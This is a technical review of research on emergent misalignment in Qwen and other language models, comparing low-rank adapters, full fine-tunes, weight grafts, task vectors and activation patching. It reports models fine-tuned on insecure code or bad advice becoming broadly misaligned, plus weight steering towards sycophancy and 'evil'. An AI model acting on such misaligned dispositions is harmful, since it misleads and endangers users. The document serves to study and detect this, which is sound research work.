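Drake and Eberstadt found a different pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, the general-purpose counterpart of the coding model. They trained one adapter at each of four ranks on the same insecure code and sampled 800 answers from each adapter.

| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure-code rate | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
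| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Misalignment fell with every increase in rank and was only about 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. The rate also fell among coherent prose answers, so the higher-rank models' more frequent code answers can't fully explain the drop.

The result for full fine-tuning is better supported. It held across four random seeds, and also across a range of learning rates and training lengths, where at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned.

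The comparison across ranks used only one seed per rank, and seeds can make a large difference. Another of Drake and Eberstadt's low-rank runs produced one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers (0.4%), while the rank-32 adapter in the comparison produced 6.6%. The gap between those two runs is wider than the gap between ranks 32 and 64. The drop from rank 1 to rank 64 is harder to attribute to chance, but the shape of the curve can't be relied on without more seeds.

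The two rank experiments gave conflicting results for very small adapters. Cundy found little misalignment at the lowest ranks, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank 1. The single-layer adapters, which used the coding model, gave results closer to Cundy's because rank 32 produced more misalignment than rank 4. The prompt format may contribute to the difference, as may the choice of model. Drake and Eberstadt used plain text without the model's chat markers, and with the usual chat format at rank 32, misalignment fell from 4.8% to 2.1%.

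Model size also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of the same ranks on insecure code, using the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, and misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A low rank is not enough by itself to make insecure code cause misalignment. The 14B model doesn't resist all harmful data, though, since a rank-one adapter trained on bad financial advice does misalign it.

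### The scarce-capacity explanation

Drake and Eberstadt explain their ladder in much the same way as Cundy. During training, the model has to raise the probability of code with security flaws. A full fine-tune has enough freedom to build a dedicated mechanism for this, but a rank-one adapter doesn't, so it does better to strengthen something the model already represents. One candidate is a malicious persona, a character who would plausibly write such code. But the persona also influences answers about marriage, money and politics, so strengthening it makes the model misaligned on those subjects too.

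If this is right, moving the model's activations towards the persona should make insecure code easier to predict. Drake and Eberstadt measured the slope of the training loss along the misalignment direction before fine-tuning. On insecure code, the slope was −0.52, compared with about zero along a random direction, so moving towards the persona does lower the loss. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so about 70% of the effect has nothing to do with security flaws, and only the rest supports the explanation.

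After full fine-tuning, the slope for insecure code was about −0.004, so the persona no longer helped with the task. This is consistent with the model having built a separate mechanism. In the 7B model the slope was close to zero from the start, which would explain why low-rank adapters didn't misalign it.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether a full fine-tune strengthens the persona early in training and suppresses it later. They saw no sign of an early rise in misalignment, which never exceeded 0.75% at any of eight checkpoints of the insecure-code fine-tune. At the first checkpoint, after 11 steps, most answers were still in prose, so a switch to answering in code hadn't hidden misalignment.

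They also tested whether the size of the update matters, rather than its rank, by repeating the full fine-tune with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. Misalignment was at most 1.1% at every penalty strength. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even the mildest penalty cut the insecure-code rate from 9.9% to 1.1%, and the stronger ones cut it to zero. There is no reason to expect a shortcut for learning the task in a model that isn't learning it, so the experiment can't show whether a small update that did learn the task would cause misalignment.

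The table is similarly weak evidence that higher ranks leave room for a dedicated mechanism. If they did, the insecure-code rate should rise with rank, but as rank increased it went from 1.4% to 3.2%, back to 1.4%, and then to 5.4%.

Another experiment supports the persona part of the explanation, though it doesn't test whether capacity matters. Drake and Eberstadt prefaced each training example with a statement presenting the insecure code as a requested, legitimate security exercise. With this framing, misalignment at rank 32 fell from 4.75% to zero. A character who writes flawed code on request need not be malicious, so training on these examples should do less to strengthen a malicious one.

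Scarce capacity doesn't explain why some full fine-tunes also cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32B model on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned, even though capacity was plentiful. They therefore propose that some data is so close to broad misalignment that learning it directly makes the model misaligned, while data that is far from it, such as insecure code, does so only when capacity is scarce.

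Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers rated for explicit harm and found that the ratings did not predict misalignment after full fine-tuning. The last column gives the size of the slope of the loss along the misalignment direction at the end of training.

| Training data | Explicit harm (rating) | Misaligned | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
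| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

Ranking the four datasets by slope gives the right order. A random ranking would do so one time in 24, and each figure comes from one seed, so the pattern is promising but needs testing on more datasets.

A larger problem is that the account is very flexible. Full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o, as Miles Wang and colleagues reported in 2025. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that insecure code is closer to misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, but they can't measure that distance. Even in Qwen, their geometric measure of distance only weakly separates medical advice from code. If the distance can differ between models and nobody can measure it beforehand, the account can fit nearly any result. The slope of the loss is more useful because researchers could use it to make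 a prediction for a new dataset before looking at the model's answers.

Results from other model families are compatible with the second route, though they don't test it closely. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. In the Llama model, an adapter trained on subtly false professional advice had a misalignment rate of 29.2%, compared with 4.0% for one trained on insecure code. Nghiem and colleagues also tracked how training shifted the models' activations along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. On the held-out bad-advice datasets, full fine-tuning and LoRA shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.91. But harmless training on mathematics problems also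 shifted the Llama and Gemma activations in that direction, though less far, so a shared direction is weak evidence that the two methods misalign a model by the same mechanism.

### Truncating a misaligned full fine-tune

The experiments so far show what small adapters can learn. To find out how a full fine-tune stores the disposition, Drake and Eberstadt grafted parts of its weight update into the base model. They took the weight delta of the 32B model trained on bad medical advice, kept only its R largest singular components, and sampled 800 answers at each of several values of R, up to 256.

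Misalignment rose steadily with R and levelled off near the rate of the full fine-tune. For a fine-tune on good medical advice, the misalignment rate stayed at the floor when the update was truncated to 1, 4, 16 or 64 components. This control shows that adding part of a medical fine-tune doesn't by itself make the model give answers that the judge rates as misaligned. Each dataset had a single training run.

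Drake and Eberstadt describe the medical misalignment as distributed and high-rank. It is not confined to the largest component of each matrix, but 256 components are only 5% of the 5,120 that a square matrix as wide as the 32B model's residual stream can have. If the misalignment rate is already close to its maximum with 256 components, most of the components contribute little to it. The update is high-rank compared with a rank-one adapter, but full fine-tuning could have used a much higher rank.

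The steady rise also has two possible causes, because each increase in R adds new directions and makes the whole update larger. The disposition might depend on many directions acting together, or it might need only a larger change along a few of them. One could test which is right by amplifying the largest components until they match the size of the full update, as Cai and colleagues did for reinforcement learning. Amplification can break the model, so one would need to check the coherence scores alongside the misalignment rate and amplify the good-advice update in the same way.

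The same truncation was inconclusive for insecure code. At some values of R, the truncated update produced a little misalignment, at most 1.5%, but an update trained on secure code showed an equal increase, so the effect is not evidence of a hidden disposition. Recovery isn't a meaningful measure here either, because the full fine-tune had almost no misalignment. The test could only have found misalignment that the largest components produced and the rest of the update cancelled out.

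Drake and Eberstadt also looked for such cancellation by running the truncated models on a fixed set of prompts and measuring how their activations had shifted from the base model's. If the largest components strengthened the persona, the shift should have a positive cosine with the misalignment direction. The cosine was negative at every R they tried, from about −0.12 with one component to −0.08 with the full update. For a rank-32 adapter trained on the same code, it was +0.14. So truncating the full fine-tune doesn't make it resemble the adapter.

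This is good evidence against treating a small trained adapter as a compressed copy of the full update. It would be stronger if Drake and Eberstadt had trained an adapter on the medical data. On that dataset they have a transplant but no small trained update from the same model to compare it with.

### Removing one part of a misaligned adapter

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried a reverse graft on three published adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that were trained on medical, financial and sports advice.

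The reverse graft subtracted the part of each adapter's weight change that writes into what Nadaf calls the persona subspace. Nadaf computed this subspace from the original model, before any harmful training, by running the model on the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of that difference form the subspace.

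The subtraction did not reduce misalignment in any of the three adapters. The subtracted part was only 0.3% of the weight change, and removing a random piece of the same size had about the same effect. In one adapter, the edit weakened the narrow behaviour, bad advice in the adapter's own field, more than the broad misalignment.

The edit therefore removed something the adapters didn't need, and it may have left in place what it was meant to remove. Nadaf points out that the three adapters' weight changes are concentrated in a different set of directions, which the adapters share. No experiment in the paper removes those directions after training. The failure is evidence against one choice of directions, but a removable part may still exist.

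Nadaf also restricted the weight changes during training. In these runs, only the matrices that write to the residual stream could change.

| Weight changes allowed | Broadly misaligned | Learned the narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 26.7% | 0.90 |
| Any except those that write into the persona subspace | 26.6% | 0.82 |
| Only those that write into the persona subspace | 11.5% | 0.51 |

The last two rows show that training results like these can settle little about where the disposition is located. When training lets the model write only into the persona subspace, the model still becomes misaligned, at a little under half the usual rate, so the subspace can carry a good deal of the disposition. But training doesn't need the subspace, because the model becomes just as misaligned as usual when it is prevented from writing there. Someone who had seen only the first result might have concluded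 that the disposition is located in the persona subspace.

A fine-tune can strengthen a persona without writing in the persona's direction, because a layer can write some other vector that later layers turn into that direction. Blocking a direction in the weight changes therefore doesn't block it in the activations. Nadaf found that the same subspace mattered a great deal in the activations.

### One direction or many

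A rank-one adapter can misalign a model by adding vectors along a single direction at one place in the network. In the rank-64 adapters that Wang and colleagues trained on other tasks, the added vectors also lay almost entirely along one line. But the added vector changes the outputs of later layers, so the change can spread to other directions.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements of the whole shift in activations fit this. With adapters trained on insecure code, the cosine between the shift and the misalignment direction was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. The cosine between two random vectors with 5,120 entries typically has a magnitude of about 0.014, so 0.17 is far above chance. But even at rank 1, about 97% of the shift's squared length is at right angles to the misalignment direction, since the square of 0.17 is about 0.03.

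These cosines are probably somewhat inflated, because Drake and Eberstadt estimated the direction from misaligned adapters. But adapters trained on secure code had a cosine of about zero, so low-rank training alone doesn't explain the positive values.

The weight changes show a similar pattern. The insecure-code adapters were concentrated on the misalignment direction at 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for the secure-code adapters. The full fine-tune on bad medical advice reached 2.4 times, but it also reached 2.0 times on an unrelated sentiment direction. So the misalignment direction hardly stands out in that model's weights, although the misaligned behaviour is much more common.

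It is also unclear whether different harmful datasets lead to the same direction. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models, and Nadaf's three adapters shifted the model's activations in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.27 between the directions from their code and medical models and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs of datasets. Directions from code models that differed only in their random seed had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise in the estimates can't explain the low values.

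The disagreement comes partly from how the researchers measured similarity. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which makes unrelated differences look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, which reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. They also compared misaligned answers with aligned ones, whereas Nadaf compared each fine-tuned model with the original. All three of Nadaf's adapters learned to give reckless advice in prose, so some of the shift they share may come from the type of text and the training recipe, which random adapters would not reproduce.

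*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) also gives evidence for a fairly compact mechanism. Resetting the outputs of five attention heads to their base-model values cut misalignment by 41% to 75% in three fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. This method edits activations rather than weights.

How spread out the disposition is therefore depends on the data, the training method and the model. Training a single rank-one adapter on bad advice misaligns a 14B model, but training one on insecure code hardly affects a model of that size. In the 32B model, insecure code causes misalignment with a low-rank adapter but almost none with a full fine-tune. A full fine-tune on medical advice causes a great deal of misalignment, spread over many components. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 family. In Gemma 2 27B, Drake and Eberstadt found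 that training on insecure code roughly doubled the rate of insecure code, from about 10% to 21%, but broad misalignment reached only 1.7%, compared with 0.5% in the control.

The most informative next experiment would use one 32B model, both datasets and several seeds. For each dataset, a researcher would train a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a full fine-tune, then graft the largest component of each of the latter two updates into the base model separately. If the component from the rank-32 adapter misaligned the model as much as the rank-1 adapter did, the two adapters would probably rely on much the same change. If it had little effect, then even within LoRA, training would spread a disposition that fits into one rank across several whenever more ranks were available.

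## Grafting whole task vectors and their differences

The simplest graft adds the entire weight delta, multiplied by a number that sets its strength. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the whole delta a task vector, written τ, and edited models with the formula

θ_new = θ_base + λτ

Adding the whole task vector to the base model at λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, so recovery is 1 for every behaviour that fine-tuning changed. This graft therefore can't show where any of those behaviours is stored. A sparse mask on the same vector can help locate a skill because it leaves most of the vector out.

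Other values of λ give models that the training run didn't produce. Those between 0 and 1 show whether a behaviour grows steadily with the update or appears at some threshold. A negative λ moves the base model away from the fine-tuned one, which tests whether the same direction also controls any of the behaviour the base model already had. Adding τ to a different recipient, such as a model fine-tuned on something else, tests whether the update still works when the other weights have changed.

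The effect is only roughly proportional to λ, because changes to different weights can amplify each other. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, both 1, and fine-tuning raises each to 1.2. The output rises by 0.44, to 1.44. Subtracting the vector instead gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a fall of 0.36. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how far a model's internal activations can depart from proportionality. The bound grows with the square of the strength and with how sharply the activations curve as the strength changes.

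### Subtracting a behaviour

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. They sampled 1,000 texts from each model and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
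| Base | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Base minus task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Base plus random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. The last model produced no toxic text because it had lost the ability to generate any text.

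They also subtracted vectors for eight image-recognition tasks from the largest CLIP model they tested. Average accuracy on those tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9%.

These experiments show that fine-tuning moved the model along a direction that also controls behaviour the base model already had. Because that direction includes every weight, the experiments don't show which weights control the behaviour.

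### Changing the recipient

Adding the vectors for two image tasks to the same base model gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and adding all eight gave 91.2%. These percentages are ratios of scores, not recovery. The vectors were nearly at right angles, which Ilharco and colleagues suspect is why they interfered so little. The gains were much smaller when they added publicly available vectors to language models already fine-tuned on another task. The average score on four tasks rose from 78.1 to 78.6, even with 427 candidate models to choose from.

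All their donors and recipients started from the same pre-trained weights, and the method requires the same architecture. A weight in one model has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in a model trained from a different starting point. But separate models may still learn similar changes in behaviour. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tuned six image–text models on eight tasks and measured how training changed the match between images and text prompts. These changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.473 between different models trained on the same task, compared with 0.227 for one model trained on different tasks. The models share part of the change in behaviour, but each may need a different change in weights to produce it.

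### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning taught, wanted or not. A model trained on sycophantic answers also learns their length, format and subject matter. One remedy is to subtract a second task vector that contains the same extras. Ilharco and colleagues did something similar when they estimated a vector for sketches of lions as

τ(sketched dog) + τ(photographed lion) − τ(photographed dog)

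The difference between the last two vectors should keep what distinguishes lions from dogs and remove what photographs have in common. Such edits raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the base model on categories with no training images.

Fierro and Roger (2025) applied the idea to dispositions and called it contrastive weight steering. They fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtract. The two task vectors can be written as

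τ₊ = s + b₊ + n₊

τ₋ = s + b₋ + n₋

Here s is what both fine-tunes learn, such as format and topic, b is the part due to the behaviour, and n is noise from the random seed and the order of the data. The difference is

w = τ₊ − τ₋ = (b₊ − b₋) + (n₊ − n₋)

The shared part s is absent from w. If the two behavioural parts are exact opposites, w is 2b₊ plus noise. Adding λw to a model should then strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting λw should weaken it.

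The shared part is most likely to cancel when training is short. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that early in fine-tuning, while the weights are still close to their base values, the task vector mostly follows the average gradient of the loss. With plain SGD, the vector after T small steps at learning rate η is about −ηT times that gradient. If format and topic contribute the same gradient in both runs, they add the same movement to both vectors. This argument is weaker for AdamW, which rescales each gradient by an amount that depends on the rest of the data.

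Cancellation can fail because any other consistent difference between the two datasets stays in w. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, w includes a direction for longer answers, and Rao and colleagues' experiments with good and bad advice showed how much answer length can matter. Unequal training also prevents full cancellation. If s is ten times as long as b₊ and one run moves 20% further along s than the other, the leftover is twice as long as b₊, which is as large as the signal. Noise doesn't cancel either, and if it is independent in the two runs, it grows by a factor of about 1.4.

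Symmetry can also distort the difference between two fine-tunes. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. If this happened in only one of the fine-tunes, their difference would have large entries unrelated to the behaviour. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) raises the problem because it subtracts two fine-tunes on the same task, one of them trained to withstand low-precision weights, to isolate that robustness. It found no earlier proof that such swaps can't happen. They seem unlikely when two short fine-tunes start from the same model, but longer training makes it less safe to rule them out.

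Even a clean difference between two models doesn't show which layers produce the behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared the weights of two versions of a 64-layer coding model, trained with reinforcement learning to make different trade-offs between correct and efficient code. The squared difference was spread almost evenly across layers 2 to 63, and the top ten singular components accounted for only 10% to 19% of it within each layer. But in hybrids built from the two models' layers, the first and last quarters had almost no effect. The middle half produced the whole shift in behaviour, and layers 24 to 31 produced about half of it.

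### Contrastive steering on sycophancy, evil and refusal

Fierro and Roger generated their training data by asking a model simple questions under a system prompt that requested either a trait or its opposite. They removed the system prompt before fine-tuning, so the model had to learn to show the trait without being asked. They used LoRA and stopped training where the loss on held-out data was lowest. They mainly compared their method with persona vectors, which are activation steering vectors for character traits.

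The test questions for sycophancy were much less like the training data than those in earlier work on activation steering. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on them. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not only its tone. The results were similar for undoing sycophancy that a model had learned from problems about greatest common divisors. In training, the user always suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was a good strategy, but in the test the user was always wrong.

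Weight steering towards evil also carried over better than activation steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions, at least when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format. Activation steering more often produced a final answer that didn't match the reasoning before it.

In the last setting, fine-tuning on school mathematics had taught a model never to refuse such problems. Fierro and Roger tried to restore refusals using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests, then tested the model on harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals on these, but activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into ordinary fine-tuning also generalised surprisingly well.

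Changing weights should have some advantage over adding a fixed steering vector, because the effect of a weight change can depend on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) compares the two methods more exactly for a block that outputs x + W₂F(x), where x is the incoming residual stream. Fine-tuning the block's output matrix, W₂, changes only the second term. Steering after the block acts on the sum, so it has to change both terms together. Neither method can reproduce everything the other does, and training them jointly worked better than training either alone.

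But the result of the comparison may depend just as much on how the steering vector was made. Persona vectors come from averaging activations, whereas weight steering trains on the examples by gradient descent. Kunda and colleagues convert a weight delta into a fixed steering vector by measuring how the activations start to change as λ rises from zero, then averaging over many prompts. The averaged vector no longer depends on the input, yet their vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than existing activation-steering methods. A well-trained steering vector might therefore have some of the advantage of weight steering. Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with only one activation method, so their results don't rule this out.

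They also tested for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions. A model can keep its score on those and still get worse at writing long answers or following instructions.

### Detecting a trait from the weights

If w points towards a trait, a fine-tune that produces the trait should move the weights in a similar direction. Fierro and Roger measured this with the cosine similarity

cos(τ, w) = (τ · w) / (|τ| |w|)

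where τ is the delta of the fine-tune under suspicion. They tried it on models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment and on controls. Apart from a few odd cases, the cosine with an "evil" vector distinguished the two groups. No one had to find a question on which the model misbehaved, which would be useful when the misbehaviour is rare or needs a trigger.

Fierro and Roger built some of the evil vectors from emergent-misalignment datasets and one from personality questions. The personality vector is the harder test, because a vector built from bad advice may partly detect advice rather than evil. LoRA worked better than full fine-tuning for this purpose, so the method is less certain to work on a full fine-tune. They also warn that a vector made from obvious evil may miss kinds of misalignment that people can't easily recognise.

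### Overlap between harmful fine-tunes

A reusable evil vector would be more plausible if different harmful datasets changed the same weights in similar ways. According to Nadaf, Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the parameters. In the three bad-advice adapters, Nadaf found eight shared directions that received about a hundred times more of the weight change than expected by chance.

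This overlap doesn't show that the directions are specific to harm. Nadaf didn't extract a matching set from harmless fine-tunes, so any training on similar answers might use the same directions. They also aren't essential to misalignment, since blocking them during training lowered the misalignment rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

The effects of training also carry over unequally between domains. Nadaf measured the gap in log-probability between prepared misaligned and aligned answers, in nats (natural-log units). Training on bad financial advice raised this gap by 51 nats on medical questions, but training on bad medical advice raised it by only 11 nats on financial questions.

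### Adding harmful updates and training on them together

If each harmful dataset pushed the model along the same disposition vector, adding the separate updates should have much the same effect as training on all the data at once. Nadaf tested this with insecure code and the three kinds of bad advice. For the first model, Nadaf trained one adapter on all four domains, using about 230,000 tokens. For the second, Nadaf trained four adapters on one domain each, using a quarter of the tokens for each, and added their deltas without further training. Nadaf trained a third model on a harmless mixture of the same size as the full harmful dataset.

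The table shows how much, in nats, each model raised the log-probability of prepared answers to unrelated questions. The last column is the rise for misaligned answers minus the rise for aligned ones.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on four harmful domains | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four harmful updates added | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained on four harmless domains | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

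Joint training raised the probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding the updates did (confidence interval 9.3 to 16.0). Nadaf chose this measure in advance and takes the result as evidence that the domains reinforce each other during training. The 12.6-nat effect was well below the threshold of about 47 nats that Nadaf set for a large one, and by the last column, the added updates did better by 9.2 nats. Among pairs of domains, financial and sports advice together gave an extra 6.0 nats, while the two pairs that included code gave no extra.

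Adding the harmless mixture's update raised the probability of misaligned answers almost as much as adding the harmful updates did, so most of the first column reflects an effect of fine-tuning in general. The judge's ratings separate the two mixtures far better, with 26.9% of answers misaligned after joint harmful training and 1.0% after harmless training. But the ratings don't confirm that combining domains increases misalignment. The single-domain models averaged 15.4%, and the difference between that and the joint model's 26.9% could be chance. The model trained on only code and financial advice reached 41.0%, higher than the four-domain mixture.

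The strength of the addition matters too. Nadaf added all four deltas at full strength, which could overshoot along any direction they share. Each single-domain update alone raised the misaligned answers by 109 to 123 nats, and the four figures sum to 472, far more than any model reached. Ilharco and colleagues tuned the strength, λ, on held-out data. Repeating Nadaf's comparison at several strengths would show whether joint training does something that addition can't.

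### A disposition as a reusable vector

Task arithmetic works best when each vector affects only its own task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls this property weight disentanglement and argues that task arithmetic requires it. For example, adding a vector for recognising satellite images can leave the model's recognition of handwritten digits unchanged. Emergent misalignment is almost the opposite, since training on one subject changes answers on others. Two misalignment vectors therefore affect answers to the same questions, and there is little reason to expect their combined effect to equal the sum of their separate effects.

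That doesn't rule out reusing a single vector on its own. Fierro and Roger's vectors came from simple questions and still changed the answers to quite different questions. This supports treating a disposition as a direction whose strength can be adjusted in models from the same base, provided someone checks the effect at each strength and in each recipient. It doesn't support assuming that a vector will produce the same amount of misalignment in another model as it did in the one where it was measured.

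How broadly a vector works may also depend on the task that produced it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on misaligned answers in one of five synthetic domains and measured how far the misalignment spread to the other four. The misalignment spread more for tasks the model had originally learned well, perhaps because the model uses the same computation for such a task in every domain. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only six tasks. If it holds, a vector trained on a task the model had learned poorly could produce many bad answers in its own domain but steer the disposition poorly in others.

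## Weight grafts compared with activation patching

A weight graft copies a component's weights, while an activation patch copies the output that the component produced. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose fine-tuning changes some early neurons so that they detect a request for capital letters, and a later attention head, whose own weights hardly change, carries that signal to the end of the prompt. Copying the head's output into the base model also copies the signal, but copying the head's weights does almost nothing because the base model's early neurons don't produce that signal.

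### Two sources of change in a component's output

Let f be the function that one component computes and h the input it receives. Both can differ between the two models, so the component outputs f_base(h_base) in the base model and f_ft(h_ft) in the fine-tuned one. An activation patch replaces the first output with the second. Adding and subtracting f_ft(h_base) splits the difference into two parts:

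f_ft(h_ft) − f_base(h_base) = [f_ft(h_base) − f_base(h_base)] + [f_ft(h_ft) − f_ft(h_base)]

In the first bracket, only the component's weights change and its input stays at its base value, as in a graft of that component. In the second bracket, the weights stay the same and the input changes because fine-tuning altered earlier parts of the network. An activation patch includes both brackets.

For example, let f = w·h. Fine-tuning raises the weight w from 1 to 1.2, and changes to an earlier component raise the input h from 2 to 5. The output rises from 2 to 6, a change of 4. The first bracket is 1.2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 0.4, and the second is 1.2 × 5 − 1.2 × 2 = 3.6.

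| Copied into the base model | w | h | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| This component's weight (graft) | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| This component's output (patch) | – | – | 6 | 4 |
| The earlier component's weights | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Both components' weights | 1.2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The graft has a tenth of the patch's effect, and most of the change comes from the earlier component. A reverse graft, which resets w in the fine-tuned model to its base value, lowers the output from 6 to 5. The effect is 1, compared with 0.4 for the forward graft, because the same difference in w now multiplies a larger input.

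A component's weights may not change at all during fine-tuning, even when its activations do. A rank-one adapter on a single MLP matrix leaves every attention head's weights unchanged, so grafting a head would have no effect, but patching a later head's activations could still transfer much of the adapter's effect. Changes in a component's weights and inputs can also cancel. If a weight w rises from 1 to 2 while its input h falls from 2 to 1, the output wh is 2 in both models. Patching that output into the base model then has no effect, but grafting the weight doubles it.

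This split applies when the researcher runs both models on the same prompt. More commonly, activation patching uses one model and two prompts, such as one with an instruction and one without. The researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second. Both runs use the same weights, so the copied activation differs from the one it replaces only because the prompts differ. The patch can show which components the model uses to respond to the instruction, but not what fine-tuning did to them.

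### What a patch overwrites

An activation patch replaces a base component's output with the fine-tuned one. If three components form a chain, where A feeds B and B feeds C, and fine-tuning changed only A, then patching any one of them restores the fine-tuned model's behaviour, because each output already contains the effect of the change to A. Grafting works only on A, because the weights of B and C did not change. Someone who ran only patches would find that all three components are important but could not tell which one fine-tuning had changed.

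Suppose a researcher copies the fine-tuned model's whole residual stream after layer 10 into the base model, at every token position. This gives the same outputs as grafting the embeddings and the first ten layers, since those weights produce exactly that stream from the same text. A later patch includes the effects of more fine-tuned layers. A patch after the last layer includes the effects of all the fine-tuned weights except the final normalisation and output weights, so it will restore nearly any fine-tuned behaviour, wherever fine-tuning changed the network.

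Patching one head is much less drastic, because all the other components still write their base values to the residual stream. But the head's output can depend on every layer before it, so if a patch in the middle of the network succeeds, the fine-tuning changes responsible could be almost anywhere in the first half.

A grafted model can generate text on its own, like any other model. With activation patching, the researcher must either run the fine-tuned model alongside the base model and copy activations at each new token, or patch only the prompt and let the base model generate the answer without further patching.

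### The two methods on instruction following

When Sun and colleagues studied the capital-letters task, grafting favoured early neurons and activation patching favoured heads in the middle layers, although both methods used the same prompts and the same internal score.

The derivation helps explain the difference. Near the start of the network, a component gets almost the same input in both models, so the second bracket is small and the two methods should give it similar scores. Deeper in the network, the inputs differ more, so patching scores can be much higher than grafting scores. Activation patching therefore probably detects the early neurons but ranks the middle-layer heads above them.

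Sun and colleagues next tested how the chosen components affect the model's answers. Disabling a few of the top-ranked heads in the instruction-tuned model sharply reduced its performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little. Disabling the early neurons chosen by grafting did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the neurons are plausible sources of the instruction signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on. The important heads also attended much more to the words of the instruction in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, as one would expect if they move information.

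However, the restoration test was not neutral between the two methods, because the paper defines restoring a group of components as grafting its weights. The heads were therefore chosen for their outputs but tested on their weights. If they matter mainly because their inputs changed, the derivation predicts poor recovery. The head grafts also left out the key and value weights, which could lower their scores further. Testing whether the heads can produce the behaviour would require copying their outputs into the base model throughout an answer.

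When Sun and colleagues grafted the top 5% of heads and neurons, the sets chosen by grafting consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching. This is good evidence that activation patching is the wrong way to choose weights to transplant, but weak evidence about how well activation patching finds the components that a running model depends on.

If the early neurons supply the heads, tracing the signal back from a head should lead to them. For each of the 20 top-ranked heads, Sun and colleagues computed which change in the head's input would most strengthen the instruction-following direction. They then used a first-order estimate to rank earlier neurons by how far fine-tuning's changes to their weights would push the input that way, and compared this ranking with the neurons picked directly by grafting.

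| Llama 3.2 3B | Overlap, best-matching head | Average overlap, 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 78% | 51% |
| Quotation marks | 71% | 48% |
| Avoiding commas | 45% | 25% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 35% |

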